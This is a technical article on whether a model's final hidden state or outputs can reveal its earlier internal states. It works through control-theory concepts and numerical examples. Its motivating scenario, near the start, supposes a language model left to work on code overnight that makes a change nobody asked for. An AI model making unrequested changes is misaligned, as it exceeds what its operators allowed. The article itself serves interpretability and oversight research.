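# Whether a Model's Final Outputs Can Reveal Its Earlier Internal States

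## Hidden states, outputs and what it means to recover one from the other

A neural network works through a long text or calculation in steps, carrying a set of internal numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Users seldom have access to the hidden state. They receive an answer, perhaps with a log of the text that led up to it. Recovering a hidden state means inferring the internal numbers at an earlier step from what remains at the end of a run. Control engineers have long studied the same problem in machines such as combustion engines, whose internal temperatures and pressures are hard to measure directly.

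Suppose a company lets a language model work on its code overnight, and in the morning an engineer finds a change that nobody asked for. The logging system saved only the model's last hidden state, a vector of internal numbers. She wants to know the hidden state two hundred steps earlier, just before the change. She has the model's weights and the text of those two hundred steps, so she can run any candidate state forward and check whether it produces the saved vector. But quite different states may lead to the same final vector, and if they do, she can't determine from that vector which of them occurred.

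Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, often have a model's outputs but not the internal states that produced them. Storing every internal number of every run is expensive, and outsiders usually receive only text. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a model could go through different internal trajectories while producing the same text, which would let the provider follow a computation that the user cannot detect. Recovering earlier states or inputs would help engineers, but it could also expose users' prompts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary who obtains internal states through a leak, a shared computing pipeline or a programming interface that exposes them, and who wants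 the user's prompt.

### Three kinds of model in one notation

Two equations cover all the cases:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

y(t) = G(h(t))

At step t, the hidden state is h(t) and the input is x(t). The update function F combines the old state with the new input. The output map G turns a hidden state into the output y(t) that an observer receives. A run starts from the initial state h(0) and ends at a final state h(T).

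A recurrent network fits this form almost exactly. It reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state of fixed size, often a single vector per layer. For text, x(t) is the current token (a word or piece of a word), and y(t) is a prediction computed from the state. Because the state never grows, the network must store everything it retains about a long text in the same number of values as it uses for a short one.

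A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a growing record instead. At every layer it computes a key vector and a value vector for each token, which later tokens use through attention. These vectors accumulate in the key-value cache. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) points out that this makes a text-generating transformer an unusual recurrent network, whose state is a matrix that gains a row with each token. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process with the cache as the state and the incoming token as the input. It also includes the vector that the last layer produces at the latest position, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. To match the equations above, h(t) has to include both the cache and this last vector, and G depends only on that vector.

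The phrase "final hidden state" is ambiguous for a transformer, because it can mean the whole cache or only the last vector. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, which describes language models in terms of control theory, uses GPT-2-small as a reference model. Each of its 12 layers caches a key and a value of 768 numbers for every token. That makes 18,432 cached numbers per token, or about 18.9 million at the model's limit of 1,024 tokens, while the last vector has only 768. A new token leaves existing cache entries unchanged, so anyone who holds the whole ordinary cache at the end also has, in its earlier rows, the cache at every earlier step. The last vector alone includes no such record. Nikolaou and colleagues study the last vector because it alone drives the next prediction, and it is also what the engineer in the example has.

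Pakniyat complains, with some justification, that control-theoretic accounts of language models keep confusing two kinds of time step, tokens and layers. Layers can serve as time steps because each token passes through all of them before the next one arrives. An "intermediate state" can thus mean the state at an earlier token or the state at an earlier layer of the same token. The two equations can describe either, but if t counts layers, F changes from step to step because an ordinary transformer has different weights at each layer.

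A looped model applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its hidden state before it produces an output, so F stays the same and t counts passes through the block. The input is typically the whole prompt, which many designs feed in again at every pass. The initial state may be a vector of zeros, a first encoding of the prompt, or random numbers. The output map acts after the last pass. A looped model that generates text also advances token by token and may keep a cache, but the question specific to looped models is whether the state after the last pass still depends on the initial state.

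### What someone wants to know and what they hold

An investigator may want to recover the initial state h(0), an intermediate state h(t), or the inputs x. These are easy to confuse, and in a transformer the distinction depends partly on how the state is defined. If the state is the cache, every run starts with the same empty cache, so h(0) is already known and the prompt is input. Liu and colleagues instead define the state as a sliding window over the most recent tokens, which makes the prompt the initial state. A theorem about recovering "the initial state" may therefore concern a user's text in one paper and a vector of arbitrary real numbers in another, and the two problems can have different answers.

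The investigator's evidence varies as much. She may have the final hidden state, the output probabilities for every entry in the vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2-small), only the sampled tokens, or a full transcript of the input and output tokens in order. Liu and colleagues note that infinitely many internal vectors lead to any given token, so a token is a much coarser observation than the probabilities behind it. A language model feeds each token it generates back in as its next input, so the output text is also part of x.

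The table shows what lies between each kind of evidence and each target.

| Evidence | Initial state h(0) | Intermediate state h(t) | Inputs x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state h(T) | Every update | The updates after step t | The merging of inputs into the state |
| Output probabilities | The output map and every update | The output map and the updates after step t | The output map and the merging of inputs |
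| Sampled text | The choice of tokens, the output map and every update | The choice of tokens, the output map and the updates after step t | For the prompt, the choice of tokens, the output map and the merging of inputs |
| Full transcript | The start's effect on the text, if the start varies between runs | A rerun of the model from a known start | Nothing, if no input is missing |

The entries are obstacles, some of which may be slight. For example, an update that only rearranges the state is trivial to undo. The bottom row differs from the others because an investigator with a complete transcript, the weights and a known start can compute the states forwards instead of working backwards.

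### When the evidence settles the state

Rudolf Kalman worked out most of control theory's standard vocabulary for these problems in 1959 and 1960. A system is *observable* if its inputs and outputs over some period determine its state at the start of that period. It is unobservable if two different starting states would produce the same outputs indefinitely.

This definition assumes that the observer knows the functions F and G, the inputs, and a whole series of outputs. In a linear system, where F and G only multiply by fixed matrices and add, she can subtract the contribution of the known inputs and then ignore them. A neural network is not linear, so the inputs can affect which differences in the state show up in the outputs at all. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, shows why a series of outputs helps, using the example of a particle that swings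 back and forth while an instrument records its position. One reading leaves the velocity completely undetermined. Two readings determine both position and velocity, unless the gap between them is a whole multiple of half the swing's period, in which case the second reading only repeats the first, up to a change of sign. An observable system may therefore reveal very little through its last output, and an engineer who has only that one vector has less to work with than the observer in the definition.

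A system is *reconstructible* (some textbooks write "constructible") if the outputs and inputs over a period determine the state at the *end* of it. Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, explains that the two properties coincide for linear systems in continuous time but can differ in systems that move in discrete steps, because several past states may lead to the same present state. The kinds of neural networks described above move in discrete steps.

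*Controllability and Observability* (Antsaklis and Michel, 2007) gives about the smallest possible example of a system that is reconstructible but not observable. The state has two slots. At each step, the number in slot 1 moves to slot 2, replacing what was there, and slot 1 becomes zero. An observer reads only slot 1. If the system starts at (3, 7), she reads 3, then 0 forever. She reads the same if it starts at (3, 9). After one step the state is (0, 3) in both cases, and she knows this because she has already read the 3, so the system is reconstructible. It is not observable because she can never find out whether slot 2 first held 7 or 9.

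The standard test confirms this. If the update is a matrix A and the output map is a matrix C, the test stacks C, CA, CA² and so on, up to as many blocks as the state has slots. The system is observable if and only if the stack's rank (its number of independent rows) equals the number of slots. Here C is [1 0] and CA is [0 0], so the rank is 1, not the required 2. Dahleh and colleagues give the matching condition for the final state: with n slots and at least n steps, the observer can determine it if and only if n updates reduce to zero every difference between states that doesn't show up in the outputs. In the two-slot system, the outputs don't depend on slot 2 and the update erases it, so the observer can't recover slot 2's initial value but can determine the final state.

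A language model with a full context window behaves similarly if the window is treated as its state, as Liu and colleagues do. Each new token pushes out the oldest. Once the model has generated as many tokens as the window holds, the prompt is gone, and anyone who has read those tokens knows everything in the window. A transformer's cache can also lose old entries. Oren and colleagues describe methods that cap its size; the simplest discards the oldest row whenever a new one arrives.

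Observability and reconstructibility are properties of a whole system and concern its complete state, but an investigator often wants to know less than that. A quantity is *identifiable* if only one value of it could have produced the observations, assuming they are free of noise. In the two-slot system, the first number is identifiable but the second is not. If two unknowns affect the output only through their product, the product is identifiable but the individual factors are not. Identifiability also depends on the set of candidates, since a measurement that cannot pick out one point on a line may still pick out one name on a short list.

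Identifiability does not account for error, so we need another term. A quantity is *practically recoverable* if it is identifiable and an investigator can also estimate it stably, given the noise and numerical precision of her data. One of Antsaklis and Michel's examples amounts to an instrument recording the position of a body that drifts at constant speed. Position and speed are both identifiable from any recording, however short. But if two readings are a hundredth of a second apart and each is off by up to a millimetre, the estimated speed may be wrong by as much as 20 centimetres a second. An error that large makes the estimate useless for a slow-moving body, even though its speed is identifiable.

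### Measuring how much of a difference survives

Many quantities fall somewhere between fully recoverable and fully lost, and researchers use tools including the Jacobian and its singular values to judge where. The *Jacobian* is a matrix of derivatives, and each entry gives the rate at which one number in a later state changes when one number in an earlier state changes slightly. Its *singular values* are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks small differences along its principal directions. A singular value of 0.001 means that a small difference in that direction is a thousand times smaller in the later state, and a value of zero means that, to a first approximation, the difference disappears.

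*Fisher information* measures how sharply noisy observations distinguish nearby values of an unknown quantity. When it is high, a slight change in the unknown visibly shifts the pattern of observations. Noticing the same change when it is low but not zero takes very precise observations, or a great many of them.

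## How rank loss, contraction and noise limit recovery

The engineer's problem is easiest to work through in a linear model, where she can calculate every quantity by hand. Suppose the hidden state has three numbers, and each step multiplies h1 by 0.99, h2 by 0.5 and h3 by 0. We call these the slow, fast and erased directions. She knows any inputs and has subtracted their contribution. After 20 steps she measures all three numbers, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.001. Before measuring, she knows only that each number in the initial state was centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, called the prior spread.

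To estimate a starting value, she divides the final reading by the fraction of the value that remains, which enlarges the reading's error in the same proportion. The slow direction keeps 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its size, so her estimate of the initial h1 is off by only about 0.0012. The fast direction keeps 0.5²⁰, less than a millionth, so her estimate of the initial h2 is off by about 1,049. That estimate is useless because she already knew h2 to within about 1 before measuring anything. She can't estimate h3 this way because she would have to divide by zero.

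| Direction | Factor per step | Share left after 20 steps | Error in the estimated start | Information about the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (h1) | 0.99 | 0.818 | 0.0012 | 9.7 bits |
| Fast (h2) | 0.5 | 0.00000095 | 1,049 | 0.0000007 bits |
| Erased (h3) | 0 | 0 | Unlimited | 0 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information, which is the average amount by which a reading reduces uncertainty about the start. Reza and Faraji (2026), in *Space-Time Information Interchangeability in Dynamical Systems*, study when a few sensors read over time can replace many sensors read at once, and they use a formula for the case where both the unknowns and the noise follow bell-shaped normal distributions. For a single direction it reduces to

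bits = ½ log₂(1 + S²)

where S is the spread that survives divided by the noise. For the slow direction S is 818, which gives 9.7 bits, enough to place h1 in one of about 800 equally likely intervals. For the fast direction S is about 0.001, and the information is under a millionth of a bit.

We can also measure this loss in bits. If a number has a spread of 1, a reading with noise of 0.001 gives about 10 bits of information about it. Each step in the slow direction removes log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, so 20 steps remove only 0.3 bits. Each step in the fast direction removes a whole bit, so all 10 are lost after about ten steps. Losing them in the slow direction would take nearly 690 steps. The engineer in the original example wanted to look back 200 steps. With these noise levels, her reading would beat her prior knowledge only in a direction that keeps at least 96.6% of its size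 at every step.

### Why a tiny singular value is different from zero

In practice, the engineer can recover neither h2 nor h3. They are lost for different reasons, and what she could do about each loss depends on the reason.

Halving a number is invertible, so two runs that start with different values of h2 still have different values after any number of steps. If she could read the final state perfectly after 20 steps, she could double the value of h2 twenty times and get its initial value exactly. The initial value is identifiable from a noiseless final state but not practically recoverable from a noisy one. Mathematicians call such a problem badly conditioned and usually measure it by the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. For the slow and fast directions together, the condition number is about 860,000 after 20 steps.

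Starting h3 at 7 leads to exactly the same final state as starting it at −4. The singular value is zero, so h3 can't be identified from the final state.

The cases differ in whether better measurements would help. They would let the engineer recover h2 more accurately but would reveal nothing about h3. If she cut her measurement noise from 0.001 to a billionth, she would recover h2 with an error of about 0.001. She could also average independent readings of the same final state, but she would need about 110 million of them to get the error in h2 down to 0.1.

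Real updates mix directions, so she needs the singular values of the whole 20-step product, not just those of each step. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of any matrix in it, so later steps can't restore what an erasing step removes. The product's rank can also be lower than that of every step. The two-slot system described earlier erases one slot per step, yet after two steps nothing of the initial state remains. In a nonlinear network, the product of the Jacobians along the run plays the same role, but only for small differences.

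Authors sometimes don't distinguish rank loss from contraction. The fast direction dies away quickly, but it still has a unique past. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) nevertheless cites dissipative systems, in which motion dies away, as ones that cannot be run backwards to a unique starting point. That claim isn't literally true of the fast direction, but it is reasonable within the paper's framework, which sorts states into cells and tracks only which cell the system is in, because contraction squeezes the contents of many cells into one.

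This suggests that an invertible contraction loses information only when something else limits precision, such as noise, rounding or a coarse output. With a coarse output, for example, the engineer might learn only whether h1 + h2 is positive at the end. The fast direction by then contributes about a millionth to the sum, so it can change the answer only if the rest of the sum is within about a millionth of zero.

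Rounding can make a reversible calculation irreversible. In *Reversible Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), MacKay, Vicol and colleagues wanted to save memory during training by recomputing hidden states backwards instead of storing them. Their networks multiply each hidden number by a "forget" value strictly between 0 and 1, which is reversible in exact arithmetic. But fixed-point arithmetic keeps a set number of binary places, so multiplying by one half drops the last bit. MacKay and colleagues stored hidden numbers with 23 binary places, which allows about 8.4 million starting values between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, 20 halvings would squeeze these values close together, making recovery badly conditioned, but would keep them distinct. With rounding, only eight values remain, each shared by over a million starting values, so the original can't be recovered from the result.

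Most networks use floating-point numbers, which store a number's scale separately from its digits. Halving a number therefore loses no information until the result is too small to represent. Information is lost when the update adds an input of ordinary size, because rounding the sum discards the halved number's last digits.

MacKay and colleagues got around the problem by saving the dropped bits in a separate buffer. In the ideal case, a forget value of z requires log₂(1/z) bits per step, the same number as in the budget above. Halving requires one bit, and multiplying by 0.99 requires 0.0145 bits. The number of bits grows without limit as z approaches zero.

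### The best error any method can achieve

Perhaps a cleverer method than dividing by the shrinkage would do better. The *Cramér-Rao bound* rules this out for a broad class of methods. In the form that Boyacıoğlu and van Breugel (2024), in *Duality of Stochastic Observability and Constructability and Links to Fisher Information*, use for dynamic systems, it reads

P ⪰ F⁻¹

Here P is the covariance matrix of the estimation errors, F is the Fisher information matrix, and ⪰ means that the error variance in every direction is at least the value given by F⁻¹. If the readings are a matrix H times the unknown state, plus normally distributed noise with covariance R, then F = HᵀR⁻¹H.

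In the example, F is 669,000 for the slow direction, 0.00000091 for the fast direction and 0 for the erased direction. The square root of one over each value is 0.0012, 1,049 and infinity, matching the table. Therefore, no unbiased method, meaning one that is right on average whatever the true starting value, can do better than dividing by the shrinkage.

The bound applies only to unbiased methods, so an engineer can beat it by ignoring her reading of h2 and always guessing zero. She will typically be off by 1 instead of 1,049. To combine her reading with her prior knowledge, she adds 1 (one over the prior variance) to each Fisher information value. Her remaining uncertainty about h2 is then 0.9999995, compared with 1 before the measurement. A neural network trained to reconstruct h2 from final states could achieve about the same error, roughly a thousandth of the unbiased bound, while learning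 almost nothing about h2 from the final state.

When a direction has zero information, F has no ordinary inverse, and many programs substitute a pseudoinverse, which leaves the zero as a zero. In this example, the program would report an error of zero for h3, even though the engineer has learned nothing new about it. *Discovering and exploiting active sensing motifs for estimation* (2025) warns about such misleadingly small values and uses a different inverse, which correctly gives an infinite error.

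### Noise inside the loop

So far the noise has entered only at the end, when the engineer takes her reading. Noise can also enter at every step and become part of the state:

h2(t+1) = 0.5 h2(t) + w(t)

Control engineers call w(t) *process noise*, as opposed to *measurement noise*. In a neural network, rounding at each step and inputs that the observer doesn't know about can both act much like process noise.

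Suppose w(t) has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the engineer can read the final state perfectly. Later steps shrink each disturbance along with the rest of the state, so the combined effect of the disturbances stays bounded. After 20 steps, that effect on h2 has a standard deviation of about 0.00115. Recovering the initial value of h2 requires dividing by 0.5²⁰, which increases the error to about 1,211. Disturbances to h1 shrink more slowly, so they build up to about 0.004 and leave an error of about 0.005 in its initial value. This is four times the error that a single noisy reading at the end would cause.

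The error in the fast direction, 1,211, is close to the earlier 1,049 but has a different cause. The earlier error came from the instrument, so a better instrument would reduce it. This one comes from process noise, which changes the course of the run, and it remains even though the engineer reads the final state perfectly. To reduce it, she would need evidence from earlier in the run or some record of the disturbances.

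Process noise limits recovery even without contraction. If a direction kept its full size at every step, the disturbances would add up like a random walk, and the error in the starting value would grow with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 0.0045 after 20. The error grows faster when noise and contraction act together. *On Independent Samples Along the Langevin Diffusion and the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (Liang, Mitra and Wibisono, 2024) derives the rates at which random processes used to draw statistical samples lose information about their starting point, which is desirable in sampling. This information eventually falls in proportion to one over the elapsed time if the process only spreads out, and exponentially if it also pulls towards a centre.

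### How much information survives each step

The *data-processing inequality* puts a general limit on all of this. If each state depends on the past only through the state just before it, then

I(h(0); h(t+1)) ≤ I(h(0); h(t))

where I is the mutual information between the two quantities. A later state can't have more information about the start than an earlier one did, and no calculation performed on the final state can create any. The rule holds for nonlinear systems too. *Information-Theoretic Characterization of Macroscopic Chaos Emerging from the Chemical Master Equation* (2026) applies it to simulated chemical reactions and finds that information about the initial state disappears faster in small systems, where random fluctuations between reactions are relatively stronger.

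The inequality allows for the possibility that nothing is lost, so on its own it says little about how long a memory lasts. *Strong data-processing inequalities* are more useful here. They apply to steps that are noisy enough, and they replace "no more than" with "no more than a fixed fraction of":

I(h(0); h(t+1)) ≤ η I(h(0); h(t)), with η < 1

*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys the known results. Its running example is a bit that flips with probability δ, which gives η = (1 − 2δ)². If the bit has a 10% chance of flipping at each step, η is 0.64, and at most 0.00013 of the original one bit of information remains after 20 steps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) applies the same idea to long chains of operations or reasoning. In these chains, η is 1 if every state leads to its own distinct successor, and 0 if every state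 leads to the same probability distribution over successors.

For a contraction with noise, Liang and colleagues proved a bound that shows what each ingredient contributes. They consider an invertible map that stretches distances by at most a factor γ, followed by normally distributed noise. If the state before the step has a normal distribution with spread σ, and the noise has spread q, their bound becomes

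η ≤ 1 / (1 + q² / (γ²σ²))

A smaller γ increases the effect of the noise because it shrinks the differences that the noise obscures. But if q is zero, the right-hand side is 1, however small γ is. This is because the proof splits the step into an invertible map followed by added noise, and all of the loss comes from the noise. The invertible map only relabels the possible states, which doesn't change how distinguishable two sets of possibilities are. The strong inequality therefore gives no loss for a noiseless invertible map, and anyone who applies it to a deterministic network needs to say where the noise comes from.

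In the fast direction with process noise, a perfect reading after one step would provide about 9 bits about the start. This falls to 4.8 bits after five steps, 0.4 bits after ten, and about half a millionth of a bit after twenty. At first, each step loses roughly one bit, and the bound is loose, with η very close to 1. Once the state's spread has fallen to about the size of the noise, η approaches γ², which is 0.25, and each further step removes about three quarters of the remaining information.

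The changing value of η also helps explain a caveat from Polyanskiy and Wu. When noise is normally distributed and only the average size of the state is limited, information can still fall at each step, but no single fraction below 1 limits how much remains for every distribution of states. A claim that "information decays exponentially" therefore depends on further assumptions about the states as well as the presence of noise.

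The coefficient η describes the best-preserved piece of information, so an η of 1 doesn't guarantee that everything survives. The noiseless three-direction update has an η of 1 because it fully preserves distinctions in h1, even though it erases h3 in a single step.

### What a series of outputs adds

The data-processing inequality concerns a single later state, but an observer who keeps a log also has outputs from earlier on. The rank test described earlier stacks C, CA, CA² and so on into the *observability matrix*, where A is the update and C the output map. As Reza and Faraji point out, passing that test isn't enough for stable recovery, because two different starting states may produce nearly identical outputs. The *observability Gramian* adds up how strongly each direction shows in the outputs:

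W = CᵀC + (CA)ᵀCA + (CA²)ᵀCA² + …

If the readings all have independent noise of the same variance, the Fisher information about the initial state is the Gramian W divided by that variance. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) shows that, in continuous time with noise of variance one, the error covariance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is the inverse of the Gramian. A large entry in W⁻¹ therefore means that a direction is poorly determined, even when W has full rank.

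Suppose the engineer can see only the sum y = h1 + h2, again with noise of 0.001 in each reading. One reading can't separate the two numbers. Two readings, at steps 0 and 1, give her

y(0) = h1 + h2

y(1) = 0.99 h1 + 0.5 h2

where h1 and h2 are the starting values. If she multiplies the first equation by 0.99 and subtracts the second, h1 cancels and she is left with 0.49 h2. Allowing for the noise in both readings, she gets h2 to within about 0.003. The Gramian gives the same answer. Its entries for these two readings are 1.98 and 1.25 on the diagonal and 1.495 off it, and the corresponding variance for h2 is 8.25 times the noise variance.

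If she starts logging late and has only the readings from steps 20 and 21, the same subtraction still cancels h1 but leaves only 0.49 × 0.5²⁰ × h2. Her error in h2 rises to about 3,011, which is about a million times the error from the first pair of readings, even though both pairs pass the rank test.

Logging for longer doesn't help much if the log starts too late. Even if she could read h2 separately at every step from step 20 onwards, forever, the error in its initial value would fall only from 1,049 to about 908. Each reading has a quarter as much information about the start as the one before it, so the total approaches a limit. A single crude reading at step 0, with an error of 0.5, would give a more accurate initial value than this endless series of precise readings.

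If the output is h1 + h2 + h3, readings at steps 0, 1 and 2 determine all three starting values, with h3 known to about 0.004. Without the reading at step 0, no number of later readings can recover h3, because the update erases that direction. Early outputs contain information that later ones lack, so an observer who wants to know the starting state should record them, even if she can only do so roughly.

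Reza and Faraji describe two opposite effects of shrinkage on recovery. Shrinkage limits the total information available about a direction, but differences in its rate help to separate directions. If h1 and h2 both shrank by a factor of 0.99, the engineer would see their sum decline slowly and could never tell them apart. The second reading is more than a scaled copy of the first only because h2 fades faster than h1.

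Reading a value late doesn't in itself lose information. Reza and Faraji also consider a ring of numbers that all move one place at each step, past a single fixed sensor. After one full turn, the sensor has read every number. Nothing in the ring shrinks, so the last reading is as good as the first, and the sensor's record is exactly as informative as a full set of sensors reading the whole ring at the start.

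All of these calculations assume that the engineer knows A, which an outsider without the model's weights may not. *Identification and Recovery of Linear Dynamics from Partial Trajectories* (Gong, 2026) examines the harder problem of recovering both the update and the initial states. An observer who always sees the same incomplete part of the state can't determine both from a single run, however long it is. She can recover both from runs that expose different parts of the state, provided that the runs also cover enough different states.

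### Why the present is easier to estimate than the start

Contraction makes a run's starting state harder to recover but its current state easier to estimate. In the original example, the engineer's prior uncertainty of 1 about the initial h2 becomes an uncertainty of a millionth about h2 at step 20, before she takes any reading. She also knows that the final h3 is exactly zero. She only needs to measure h1, and her reading gives its value to within 0.001.

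Boyacıoğlu and van Breugel set out the two problems side by side. For a single direction that shrinks by a factor a, with measurement noise of standard deviation r and no process noise, the Fisher information changes as follows when a new reading arrives at step k:

- *About the start:* add a²ᵏ/r².
- *About the present:* divide the existing information by a², then add 1/r².

In the fast direction, a² is 1/4. Each new reading adds less information about the starting value than the one before, while the information the engineer already has about the present value grows fourfold at every step, because the differences between possible values shrink. A reading of h2 at step 0 with an error of 0.001 determines its value at step 20 to within about a billionth. The rule for the present assumes an invertible update, so it doesn't apply to the erased direction, where a² is zero and the rule would divide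 by it. The engineer knows the present value in that direction without any readings.

The same thing happens in larger systems. Engineers often estimate a current state with a *Kalman filter*, which predicts each new state from the last estimate and corrects the prediction using the latest reading. *Degenerate Kalman filter error covariances and their convergence onto the unstable subspace* (2016) shows that when the model is exact, with no process noise, the filter's remaining uncertainty converges onto the directions that don't contract, because errors in the contracting directions shrink without correction.

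Process noise limits how accurately anyone can know the current state, but contraction keeps the uncertainty small. With disturbances of 0.001 per step and no readings, the engineer's uncertainty about the current h2 settles at about 0.00115. The same accumulated noise left her with an error of 1,211 in its initial value. If she also takes a reading at every step, with measurement noise of 0.001, her uncertainty about the current h2 falls to about 0.0007. Each reading has less than a quarter of the weight of the next in her current estimate, so old readings soon have little effect. Reza and Faraji use this kind of exponential forgetting to calculate how short a window of recent readings can be while still letting an observer estimate the current state nearly as well as from the full record.

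## What survives when trajectories settle onto an attracting manifold

In the linear model, differences along each direction shrank by a fixed factor at every step. A neural network is nonlinear, so its Jacobian changes from state to state, and a difference can grow at one step and shrink at the next. The information that survives can be a position along a curve rather than along a fixed direction, or only which of two resting states the system has reached.

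### When all trajectories converge

The simplest case is a system in which every pair of trajectories draws together. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine published a general test for this in 1998, and *Analytical SLAM Without Linearization* (2015) traces its roots to work in numerical analysis from 1949 onwards. They stated the main theorem for continuous time, but as *Neuronal networks and controlled symmetries, a generic framework* notes, it has a version for systems that move in steps:

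JᵀM′J ⪯ γ²M, with γ < 1

Here J is the Jacobian of one step. M is a *metric*, a matrix that defines the length of a small difference at the current state, and M′ is the metric at the next state. The condition requires each step to shrink every small difference, measured this way, to at most γ times its previous length.

The condition applies only to neighbouring states, but it implies that distant states converge too. Any two starting states can be joined by a path, and the system moves every point on it. Each step multiplies the length of every short piece of the path by at most γ, so the whole path shrinks at least as much, and the distance between its two ends can't exceed its length. If γ is 0.9, the 200 steps in the engineer's original problem reduce the path to less than a billionth of its length. Her final state then depends on the inputs and hardly at all on the starting state.

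This result only bounds the remaining gap from above. In the linear model, the fast direction and the erased direction both satisfy its condition, so contraction can show that a starting state cannot be recovered in practice, but not whether it is identifiable.

### Long-run growth rates

Many systems contract in some directions and not in others. *Lyapunov exponents* describe the directions separately. Multiply the Jacobians along a run of T steps, and let σᵢ(T) be the i-th singular value of the product. The i-th exponent is

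ℓᵢ = the limit of (1/T) ln σᵢ(T) as T grows

In the linear model, the exponents are −0.010, −0.693 and minus infinity. Dividing the first two by ln 2 gives the same losses as before, 0.0145 bits and 1 bit per step. A positive exponent means that nearby trajectories separate exponentially, which is characteristic of chaos.

Even modest differences between exponents produce enormous differences between singular values. Suppose a hidden state has 768 dimensions, with ten exponents near zero and the other 758 at −0.5 or below. After 80 steps, the smaller singular values are at least e⁴⁰ times smaller than the ten large ones, a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁷. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the computed product of the 80 Jacobians is numerically indistinguishable from a matrix of rank 10. The exact product is still invertible if every Jacobian is.

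The same collapse makes the exponents harder to compute. In *Degree-of-Freedom and Optimization-Dynamic Effects on the Observability of Kuramoto–Sivashinsky Systems*, Frank, Pughe-Sanford and Grauer (2025) followed a set of directions through a chaotic simulation and had to make them perpendicular again every two time units, because otherwise they would all have turned toward the fastest-growing direction. Exponents are also long-run averages, so an engineer interested in one short run should compute that run's singular values.

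### Falling onto a curve

An example with two numbers, u and v, shows what a late state can preserve. Let w = v − u² be the state's height above the curve v = u². At each step,

u(t+1) = 0.99 u(t) + 0.1 w(t)

w(t+1) = 0.5 w(t)

and v = u² + w. The height halves each time, so a state that starts one unit above the curve is within a thousandth of it after ten steps. It then slides slowly along the curve towards the origin. The curve is an attracting manifold with one dimension, inside a space with two.

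The height leaves a trace before it disappears, because it pushes u sideways at every step. Adding up these pushes gives

u(t) = 0.99ᵗ [u(0) + 0.204 w(0)] − 0.204 × 0.5ᵗ w(0)

where 0.204 is 0.1 divided by 0.99 − 0.5. The last term soon becomes negligible. Late observations therefore reveal only the combination c = u(0) + 0.204 w(0).

Three runs start at (u, v) = (1, 1), (0.796, 1.633) and (1.408, −0.017). Their heights are 0, 1 and −2, but c is 1 for all three. After 20 steps, they are all at about (0.818, 0.669) and agree to within two millionths. The set of all starts with the same c is called a *fibre*. Each fibre crosses the attracting curve exactly once, at u = c, and trajectories from the same fibre approach each other at the fast rate at which the height shrinks.

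Suppose the engineer reads both u and v at step 20, with an error of 0.001 in each. From u alone, she can determine c to within about 0.0012. Near c = 1, her error in w(0) is about 2,000, so she can't work out u(0) or v(0) from the readings. But if she knew beforehand that u(0) and w(0) each had a spread of 1, knowing c would reduce her uncertainty about u(0) from 1 to about 0.2. She can partly recover the start, but its position along the fibre remains unknown. If she assumed the run began on the curve, she would get (1, 1), which is wrong for two of the three runs.

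The example also shows why contraction theory needs a metric. At (1, 1), one step stretches some small differences in u and v by about 11%. If we measure differences in c and w instead, they all shrink, by 1% in c and by half in w. Because differences in c shrink too, the late state eventually reveals nothing useful about c. With readings this noisy, that happens after roughly 700 steps.

### Partial recovery in practice

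An intermediate stage like this arises whenever some differences fade much faster than others. Physicists have studied it in the hot plasma that forms when heavy atomic nuclei collide. Heller, Jefferson and colleagues (2020) followed clouds of possible starting states through simplified models of the expanding plasma in *Hydrodynamic attractors in phase space*. In a model that describes the plasma by two numbers, its temperature and the temperature's rate of change, each cloud flattened into a line. One cloud flattened early, while still far from the attractor, and two others flattened much later. In a model with three numbers, the clouds shrank from three dimensions to two and then to one.

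At late times in these models, the temperature depends on the initial state only through a single constant. *Initial state and approach to equilibrium* (Spaliński, 2022) identifies this constant as the overall energy scale of the collision. An observer could therefore recover the energy scale from a late state, but almost nothing else about how the plasma began.

Counting the surviving dimensions is harder when the manifold bends. Principal component analysis finds the straight directions in which a set of points varies most, but points on a one-dimensional curve such as v = u² vary in two straight directions. Heller and colleagues applied this method to 240 starting points that spanned five dimensions of a 16-dimensional space. The second component stopped shrinking late in the simulation, and they suggest that the method may not have handled a curved region well.

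### Basins, cycles, lines and chaos

The information that survives depends on the attractor, the set of states that trajectories approach and then remain in. Some systems have several attractors. One example is the single-number system h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), where tanh is a function common in neural networks that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Positive starting values settle at about 0.96 and negative ones at about −0.96. An attractor's *basin* is the set of starting values that lead to it. Starting values of 0.2 and 2 produce results that agree to more than a dozen decimal places after 20 steps, so the final value reveals little beyond the sign of the starting value, which is one bit if both signs are equally likely. Yet starting values of 0.001 and −0.001 end nearly two units apart, because differences grow near the boundary between basins.

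Other systems settle into a repeating cycle, where the phase survives. Suppose a state circles the origin at radius r and angle θ, with

r(t+1) − 1 = 0.5 (r(t) − 1)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.3 + 0.1 (r(t) − 1)

As the radius approaches 1, any initial excess in radius turns the state a little further. At late times the angle is θ(0) + 0.2(r(0) − 1) + 0.3t. The part that depends on the starting state, θ(0) + 0.2(r(0) − 1), is the *asymptotic phase*, and starting states that share it form a fibre. Without noise, the system never loses this phase, but the engineer has to know how many steps the system has taken to recover it. Process noise makes the phase wander like a random walk.

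A line of fixed points preserves a state's position along it. If we change 0.99 to 1 in the curve example, every point on the curve becomes a fixed point. A state that starts at u(0) with height w(0) then settles at u = u(0) + 0.2 w(0), so the system can store that value indefinitely.

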